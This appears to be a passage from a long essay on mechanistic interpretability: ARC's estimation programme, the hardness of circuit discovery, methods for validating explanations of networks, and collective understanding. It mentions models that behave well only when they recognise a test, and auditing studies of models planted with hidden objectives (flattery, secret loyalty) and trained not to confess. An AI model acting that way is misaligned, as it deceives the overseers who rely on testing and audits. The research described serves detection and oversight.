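The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, now asks for accurate estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the standard that a program given an explanation of a network should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would in the same computing time.

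Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knows the three conditions, and knows that they are independent, can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million inputs in total.

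The program has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the output was 1 for all 100 inputs it has tried, but nothing it has found in the structure supports predicting anything except 0. Sampling would give an average of about 1. ARC's program may count only those 100 cases as 1 and must still predict 0 for the rest. The reason for this counterintuitive rule is that a model may behave well whenever it recognises a test, so its test results may not show how it behaves otherwise. ARC also requires an explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply contain the right answer.

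Some facts have no explanation shorter than a calculation. ARC gives the example of a network that receives 100 bits but uses only the first 10, and happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. A good explanation includes the fact that only 10 bits matter. But there is no reason for the 49%, so the program has to calculate it by trying the combinations.

ARC believes that every network has a good explanation, while Lillicrap and Kording believe that capable networks have no short one. These beliefs are compatible because ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read.

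So far ARC has met its standard for some networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the activations one layer at a time, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower in practice because ARC had not tuned it for the hardware. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than those sampling could usefully detect.

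If a network's weights are random numbers, nobody can compress them, yet a general method predicts the network's average behaviour. Winer captures this difference with a second measure, sophistication, which is roughly the length of the part of a description that covers an object's pattern and leaves out its accidental details. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, since "it's random" covers everything important about it.

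Trained networks are much harder, because training creates complicated dependencies between neurons that the method doesn't track. ARC plans to deal with this by recording structure during training, but Winer says that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. When ARC released it, the largest network that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

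In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director divides its programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The director thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprise of this kind. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. Nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple mathematics problems, though anyone can measure the rate.

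### How hard it is to find a circuit

ARC's second bet is about the difficulty of searching, which theorists have also studied for circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed many versions of the search in ordinary layered networks. In one, the task is to find a small set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network on a particular input. Trying every set is impractical, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt, no method can solve it for every network in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

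Finding a small circuit that agrees with the network on every input is harder still. Running a circuit once checks it on only one input, and confirming full agreement means ruling out even one exception among an astronomical number of inputs. Complexity theorists put such problems in a class called Σ₂, one level above NP.

Many of the searches remain hard even for networks with few layers or for circuits of limited size. Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest is often hard too.

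Some less ambitious searches are easy. A researcher can find a circuit that works and has at least one necessary neuron by removing neurons in any fixed order until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons. Finding neurons that are strongly active on one set of inputs and not on another is also easy, because it requires only checking each neuron in turn.

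These theorems apply to the worst case. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, theorists typically construct examples that encode a difficult logical puzzle, and gradient descent may seldom produce anything like them. Scheduling is NP-hard in general, but engineers routinely solve very large scheduling problems because the ones they meet in practice have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure too, though they think the evidence so far is against it. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers clearly have it, but they are tiny and their task is simple.

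The theorems also leave open whether a short description exists, since a network could contain a circuit of ten neurons that no fast method can find. Most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that, in a reasonable time, nobody can learn anything from the code except what the program does. In the extreme case, a network scrambled this way could have a short, readable original that nobody could recover from the weights. This possibility is one of Winer's reasons for wanting to watch the structure form during training.

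### Whether the difficulty comes from the data

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network has a short description because the world is complicated. If a network has to store a great many facts, no description of it can be shorter than those facts.

Some kinds of knowledge have no short description. Two networks might each be able to answer a million questions. One multiplies any two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a line of code can replace it. The other gives the telephone numbers of a million people, each a random string of seven digits. Each telephone number takes about 23 bits, so any description that preserves all the answers needs about 23 million bits, or nearly three megabytes.

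But the telephone network may be the easier one to understand. "Find the name and read out the number" could describe how it works, and each entry makes sense without the others. Its description is long, but its sophistication is low. The argument from data therefore shows that a description of a network's facts can't be short, though a description of the procedures that use them may still be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the data. They argue that natural laws make the world compressible and that a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned this structure. They also conjecture that humans can understand whatever algorithms allow a network to generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it, which is a reason to hope that the principle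 is true but not evidence that it is.

AlphaZero poses a problem for both sides. It can handle positions it has never seen, and everything it learned from follows from a few pages of rules, so the source of its skill can be described briefly. Yet nobody has turned that into a short account of how it plays. The obstacle seems to be the enormous amount of calculation needed to get from the rules to good play. It can't be a mass of facts about the world, because AlphaZero had none. Winer suggests that the right description of such a network might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

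The data also affects how short a description appears to be. A brief account that works on ordinary web pages might need many extra clauses to cover some of the stranger texts that testingthewaters lists, such as "glitch tokens" (odd strings that trigger strange behaviour) or the documents about a model's intended character that developers emphasise late in training. A claim that a network is compressible therefore needs to specify which inputs it covers.

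### What evidence of incompressibility would look like

Failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists. The networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency until someone reordered the numbers. People can show that a network is compressible by producing a short description, but they have no equally direct way to show that it isn't. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can use them to prove that a particular string has no shorter program.

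Training a model on randomly generated facts could indicate how much of its size goes on storing facts. If a model trained on a million random seven-digit telephone numbers can recite them all, then almost certainly no description that preserves this ability is much shorter than 23 million bits.

Procedures are harder to test. Larger models need more neurons per token, but this doesn't settle whether a short description exists, because a short rule can govern many neurons, as the area under a curve does in the networks that add. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by hiding known short algorithms in some networks, training others on the same tasks, and searching both with the same methods. If the methods consistently recovered the hidden algorithms but found none in the trained networks, it would be hard to blame the methods for the failure.

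ARC's programme may provide evidence too. Winer writes that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag", and *Returning to ARC* gives a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Such a failure might only mean that the explanations are too hard to find. But if no explanation of a network, even one as long as the network itself, helped a program predict the network's behaviour, then no short explanation would help either.

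## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

Searching for the algorithm inside a network is of little use unless researchers can recognise the right one. They can test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where they studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as a neuroscientist would study a brain.

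### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor at every moment and break any part they chose. The three behaviours they studied were starting up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Engineering students already learn what a satisfying explanation of the chip looks like. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores on the chip. The unit that does the adding consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

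Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 200 stopped two. A further 186 each stopped only one game, but those transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from this test that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

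The other methods produced a mixture of facts and false leads. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method that infers influence from timing found, correctly, that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Nothing in these results would have led anyone to the cycle of instructions or to the adders.

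Jonas and Kording accept that brains and microprocessors differ greatly, but see little reason to think the same methods would work better on brains. They give more weight to the limits of their own experiment. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also say that someone who already had the idea of an adder could have looked for one.

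Artificial networks may be easier cases because researchers can choose a network's inputs freely and test specific guesses about the steps between input and output. The prompts about Dallas and Oakland, for example, differed in little except the state that the model had to work out. The reason people usually give is that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. But Jonas and Kording could do all of this with their simulated chip, and it wasn't enough for them to understand it.

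### Labels and the data used to check them

The simplest test of a neuron's label is to look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and see whether they share a theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this test can mislead because the theme can change with the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, one neuron in BERT's last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it was most active for sentences that began with a date and described an event, and among sentences from novels, for those in which a character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

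The researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It puts similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but what they share can differ between collections and need not be what the direction represents. Some patterns held more widely. For 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation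 rose. For 7.4% of pairs, this happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

Testing a label on several kinds of text is a good defence against this illusion, but not against labels that are accurate and unrelated to what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. An AI system described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

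The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still passes on a lot of information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and an AI system can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random input every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The later layers of the trained networks contained features that responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few.

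Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights helps us tell whether training produced the thing being labelled. We can't learn this from the random directions that Tigges and colleagues used.

How researchers score a label also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. It is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

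| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at strong activations is using the second column, where "pet" ties with "animal". It also ties with "dog" in the third column. Only the overlap, the score that Bau and colleagues used for network dissection, distinguishes the correct label, "pet", from both alternatives.

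Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scores for how well a label fits. In the first, they took a correct label and randomly removed it from half the inputs it applied to, which made it too narrow. In the second, they randomly added it to other inputs until it covered twice as many, which made it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases, but only five of the 18 reliably did, including overlap and ordinary correlation.

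Plain accuracy did badly because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, a label that covers those 10 and 10 others is still right 99.9% of the time, while its overlap with the neuron's active inputs drops from 1 to 0.5. The score OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL neurons was a correlation, but it failed too. It combined the strongest activations with a small random sample, which would seldom include the inputs that a broad label wrongly covers.

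A score must at least pass both checks. Even then, a good score shows only that people know when a unit is active, which may reveal little about the unit's function, as with the transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen.

### From activity to mechanism

A network can contain information it never uses. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers.

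Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that activations represent a property only if they meet three conditions. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations, removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it must be able to make the model mistakenly treat an input as having the property. The features for US states in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet the third condition, because inserting the California features made the model answer as if Dallas were in California.

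Ablation, which means switching a part off, shows whether the network depends on that part but not what the part does. It can also mislead people about how much the part matters. When researchers switch off some of a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words), later components partly make up for the loss, so the heads can seem less important than they are. Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing properly, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden change also disrupts the regions that receive signals from the silenced region.

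Researchers who study circuits have tests that partly allow for such backups. A circuit should be faithful (it does what the whole network does), complete and minimal. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out the second requirement, the difference

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set of parts K taken from the circuit. Here F measures performance, C is the circuit, M is the whole network and ∖K means "with K removed".

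Suppose part A of a network does a job and part B takes over only when A fails. A circuit that contains only A is faithful, meaning it behaves like the full network. But if researchers remove A from both, the network still works and the circuit doesn't, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B fixes this. B also passes the test for minimality, because removing it makes a difference once A is gone. Nobody can run the full test for completeness on a large circuit, since it covers every set of parts, and even 30 parts form about a billion sets.

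For Hu and colleagues, these are all cases of people inferring more than their evidence supports. They begin with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it, and then propose five principles:

- Researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as the neuron or the circuit, as a hypothesis. If they find a selective neuron, for example, they should check whether the information survives in the other neurons without it.
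- They should distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
- They should distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. This means stating the part's supposed operation, then predicting what will change after an intervention and what will stay the same.
- They should find out how the parts depend on one another. In mice, neurons on both sides of the brain prepare a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. Each side can therefore restore the other, which studying one side alone would not have revealed.
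- They should look for what stays the same across networks and training runs, and change the unit if necessary. Retrained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that still occupy much the same region of the activation space.

The third principle is probably the most demanding. If we know only that a transistor is a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", we can predict that the game will fail without it, but nothing more specific. If we know that the transistor carries a 1 to the next digit, we can predict which sums will come out wrong.

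### Replacing, editing and rebuilding

To test an explanation of what part of a network computes, researchers can replace that part's output with the output the explanation predicts. They often test sparse autoencoders this way, replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They report what fraction of the increase in loss this avoids, compared with removing the activations. Suppose a model's loss is 3, and it rises to 8 when researchers replace one layer's activations with zeros but only to 3.25 when they use the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 95% of the increase, but under the scaling law used as an example in section 3, the model would have had a loss of 3.25 with about a fifth of its training compute.

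The replacement test also checks the numbers but not the labels people attach to them. Some features help rebuild the activations but hardly affect the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these features effectively free parameters, and labeling them wrongly would not change the test result.

Researchers learn more by predicting the result of an edit to a network and then making the edit, as Stander and colleagues did when they flipped the signs of two numbers. A surprising prediction that comes true is good evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict something else. But an edit can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against a popular method for swapping quantities that are spread over many neurons. The method's defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and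 control the network. This is a fair defence of the explanations' usefulness, but it doesn't show that the network normally works as they describe.

Cammarata and colleagues tested their explanation of the curve detectors by rebuilding the function from it. This is hard to do from a vague explanation, which doesn't specify what the weights should be. A successful rebuild shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, but it can't by itself show that the original network uses that algorithm, since two different programs can give the same answers. Compact proofs have a similar limit, although they cover every input.

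### Looking for what someone else has hidden

Most of these tests have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Researchers can create one by training a model to have a hidden property, then asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, among other methods.

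Testing methods on a single model can't show which are generally useful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour each time, and succeeded if any guess was right.

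The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

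The agent was partly at fault because it ignored useful evidence from some tools, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into the right guess. Someone can also name a hidden behaviour without knowing anything about its mechanism, so these games test whether a method gives useful clues more than whether its explanations are correct. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

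Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of computer code and gave the wrong range for the numbers it could produce in 26 of 30 answers. The researchers then renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which didn't change how the code worked. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after that, so the original names had caused it.

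They collected many such cases and asked another AI system to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor always saw the original conversation. Some versions could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (the tool from section 5 that describes activations in sentences) or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

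The tools usually detected both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but they rarely connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

This directly tests the minimum standard that testingthewaters proposed, that an explanation should improve on what people can predict from the prompt, and the tools didn't meet it. However, Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could intervene might have found out the answer instead of predicting it, so the result doesn't count against explanations based on swapping features, such as the one for Dallas and Austin.

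### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. They trained one with two inner layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case.

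The researchers first searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that fit their activations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, the swaps of internal states described in section 4. Every swap had the predicted effect for 159 matches, which included matches for both algorithms.

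As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the count, at least up to four functions.

These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain two working copies of an algorithm. The test for completeness would also reject a circuit that left out a backup. The finding that two different algorithms both passed every swap is harder to dismiss.

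The small size of the task probably contributes. XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few experiments in which two algorithms could give different results, while a language model accepts a huge variety of text. The lower counts for networks with several tasks fit this explanation. But a larger network also has many more places where a match could occur by accident. In a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

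Having two different explanations of a network may not matter if they agree on every possible experiment. People could then use whichever is convenient, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Explanations that agree only on the experiments done so far are more dangerous, because they may lead to different predictions about a new input or a modified network.

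### Choosing between explanations

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation of a mechanism must be about the network itself and not, for example, the software that selects words from its output. It must refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causes step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

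Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a list of virtues from the philosophy of science to choose between explanations that qualify. Besides fitting the known results, a good explanation should be consistent and simple, successfully predict new results, cover many results with the same few ideas and, if possible, appeal to general laws. They treat these virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not just as qualities scientists like.

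They give most of the virtues a mathematical definition. From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it would raise

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose someone has labelled a neuron "cars" and then finds that it responds to a picture of a toaster. Adding "and that toaster" might improve the fit by 5 bits but take 12 bits to state, so the change makes the explanation worse. If the neuron responds to ten different toasters, adding "and toasters" might gain 50 bits for the same 12, and the label should change.

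We can also measure how much an explanation gains by covering several results with one idea. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of adding months correctly and a 50% chance of adding weekdays correctly. The chance that it can do both is 25% if it uses two independent mechanisms, and 50% if it uses one mechanism for both. If the model turns out to do both, the explanation with one mechanism gets credit for having made that result twice as likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think most research on circuits neglects this kind of unification because it studies one task at a time.

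Simplicity is harder to measure, because different measures can rank the same explanations differently. A sparse autoencoder with a million features might describe an activation using one of them, while another with a thousand features needs two. The first description is simpler if we count active features. But the two are about equal in length, because picking one feature from a million takes about 20 bits, and so does picking two from a thousand, one after the other. Counting active features therefore favors splitting features endlessly, as described in section 2, while measuring length gives researchers a reason to stop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure for explanations of networks is still an open question.

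The virtues don't always determine which explanation is best when several pass every test. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the virtues can conflict.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with a dispute over networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, for which two groups published inconsistent explanations. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed, and they checked their fuller explanation with compact proofs, a test that neither older explanation could pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because these proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. The episode suggests that virtues such as simplicity are most useful for rejecting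 explanations patched to fit old results and for deciding which experiment to try next. If two explanations are equally simple and no available experiment separates them, it is reasonable to favor neither.

Some explanations that seem tied are compatible because they describe the network at different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying, attributed to Dmitry Vaintrob, that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". For example, the clock method fills in the details of the template for modular addition, so the two conflict only if someone claims that the template is a complete explanation.

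## Whether understanding can be shared between people and with AI systems

Several researchers may each correctly explain a different part of a network without any of them understanding the whole. This is probably unavoidable with a large language model, since nobody can keep hundreds of thousands of neurons in mind. But nobody keeps all of particle physics in mind either, and physicists still say they understand a good deal about particles. If a community can understand something that none of its members fully understands, the limits of one person's memory matter less than Lillicrap and Kording supposed.

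### Relying on other people's evidence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe a claim without ever having had the evidence for it, as he believed that smoking causes lung cancer. If Ann has evidence for a claim, and Ben has good reasons to think that Ann has done the necessary research, Ben has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if he could never follow her evidence. But Ben's reasons are about Ann and add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people who trust one another must end with somebody who has the evidence.

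Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment that found 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. The physicists spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data. They then split into five groups to analyse the pictures, and one group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. The resulting article had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was calculated. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require.

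Research on networks can have the same structure. Suppose Ann has tested a feature in a language model and knows that it stands for Texas. Ben has measured how it affects later features. Carla trusts them both and concludes that the model works out the state before it names the capital, and Dev believes her conclusion when he reads it. Hardwig offers two ways to describe such a case. Either Dev knows the conclusion "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but notes that the second option preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it.

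### Whether one person can tell another what she understands

Dev may know that Carla is right and still not see how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Some philosophers think nobody could give him this understanding by telling him. Linda Zagzebski wrote that "knowledge can be acquired by testimony, whereas understanding cannot be" (quoted in Boyd's *Testifying Understanding*, 2015). She thought a good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student might come to understand. Alison Hills, whose list of abilities appears in section 1, takes a similar view. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

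Boyd replies that this is true only of things that are hard to understand. Someone who is told that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play as soon as she understands the sentence. How easy something is to understand depends on the listener. An experienced boxer can learn how to beat a left-handed opponent by being told that it is like beating a right-hander, except that she must counter the left hand instead of the right, but a novice who is told the same thing still has to train.

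Zagzebski could answer that the boxer did the grasping herself. Boyd accepts this but points out that a listener also has to make sense of a sentence before she can gain knowledge from it, and nobody concludes from this that testimony can't pass on knowledge. Boyd's point seems right, and it explains why specialists in interpretability can learn so much from one another's papers. For someone who already knows how features and layers work, a sentence about the Texas features may be enough.

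People may not be able to pass on an understanding of a whole network in this way. Boyd concedes that entire subjects, such as quantum mechanics, are usually too complex and contain too much information to pass on like this. A large network seems at least as difficult, so an understanding of it would probably have to stay spread over many people.

### What it takes for a group to understand

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) argues that a group can fail to understand something even when most of its members understand it. In Boyd's example, one historian believes that Rome fell because of barbarian invasions and another believes that it fell because of corruption. Either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right and understands the fall of Rome to some degree. But they reject each other's explanations, so anyone who asks the pair why Rome fell will get no consistent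 answer. Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand the fall of Rome, contrary to the simplest account, which is that a group understands something when most of its members do.

Counting votes on individual claims doesn't help. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the Dallas question contained both a two-step route through Texas and a more direct route to "Austin". Suppose three researchers disagree about which routes the model uses:

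| | Accepts the two-step route | Accepts the direct route | Accepts that both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Researcher 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group accepts the full explanation if its members vote on each route separately, but rejects it if they vote on the explanation as a whole. Boyd adapts this problem from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and claims only that anyone who defines a group's understanding by counting its members' beliefs needs a reason to prefer one way of counting, not that the problem is insoluble.

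Boyd prefers an account based on how a group's members depend on one another. Four friends can pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone, so the group literally has a grip that no member has. By analogy, a group grasps an explanation if the explanation is represented somewhere within it and its members rely on one another. Each must recognise that she is contributing to a shared goal that none of them could reach alone. In a large laboratory, where most people know only their own team, it is enough for the teams to rely on one another.

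Boyd compares two garages with equally skilled mechanics. In one, the specialists in brakes, engines and wheel alignment trust one another and pass cars along in an agreed order. In the other, they work separately and keep rechecking one another's repairs. Suppose a car makes a noise because of a combined fault in its brakes and alignment. Both garages may get rid of the noise, but only the first is likely to find its cause and be able to explain it to the owner, because its brake and alignment specialists combine their findings.

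The example gives a good reason to think that communication matters, but a weaker reason to think that trust does. Rechecking wastes time in a garage where the mechanics already know how to fix cars, but in research it often shows people that they were wrong. Wu and colleagues, for instance, repeated an earlier team's experiments on networks that combine rearrangements and found that the results were weak evidence. A research community needs members who rely on one another's work and also test it.

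### A pile of insights and a grasp of the whole

In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) asks when it makes sense to say that a group understands something. He takes understanding to consist of abilities much like those on Hills's list, so someone who has memorised a few answers has too few of these abilities to count as understanding. He imagines testing groups with a carefully designed exam.

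In his "Composite Class", people chosen at random, some of them experts, take turns adding answers to one exam paper. Some answers show real understanding, but that understanding belongs to the people who wrote them. The paper is a jumble, and treating the class as a single thinker would not help predict what it will write next. A class that writes down whatever most members agree on would be more consistent, but saying what "the class" thinks would still be shorthand for saying what most of its members think.

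The "Expert Planet" is at the other extreme, with each inhabitant playing one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet as a whole answers like the expert, but its answers can't be translated in any simple way into the inhabitants' beliefs. Delarivière argues that the planet itself understands. Real groups fall in between. The more a group's answers depend on how its members interact, and the less on what any of them already thought, the better the reason to credit the group with understanding. He leaves open whether any existing group qualifies.

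Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, objects to this kind of reasoning. He argues that when people say a group solved a problem, they need mean only that several agents together brought about the solution, even if none could have done so alone. They need not suppose that there is an extra agent besides the members.

That dispute matters little for the study of networks. Both sides can agree that a crew steered a ship safely into port, and both can ask whether a research community can answer questions that cut across its specialities. Suppose one team understands how a model recognises requests for malicious software, and another understands how it processes scrambled spelling. If they can work out together what the model will do with a scrambled request for malicious software, they have begun to combine their insights. They are closer to the Composite Class if they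 can only hand over two separate reports.

The Expert Planet also shows why a group's success isn't always enough. Its inhabitants may know nothing about the subject of the exam. If a community understood a network only in that way, none of its members would be any better at seeing what depends on what. For people to supervise AI systems, at least some individuals need to understand how the pieces fit together, even if they have to trust others about the pieces.

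### Explanation as slow, collective work

Jessica Thompson, who uses artificial networks to study the brain, is more hopeful because researchers work in communities. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) writes, "Science is ultimately a slow, social project, not an individual one". She allows that a whole field can be said to understand something, and expects some questions about brains and artificial networks could take generations to answer.

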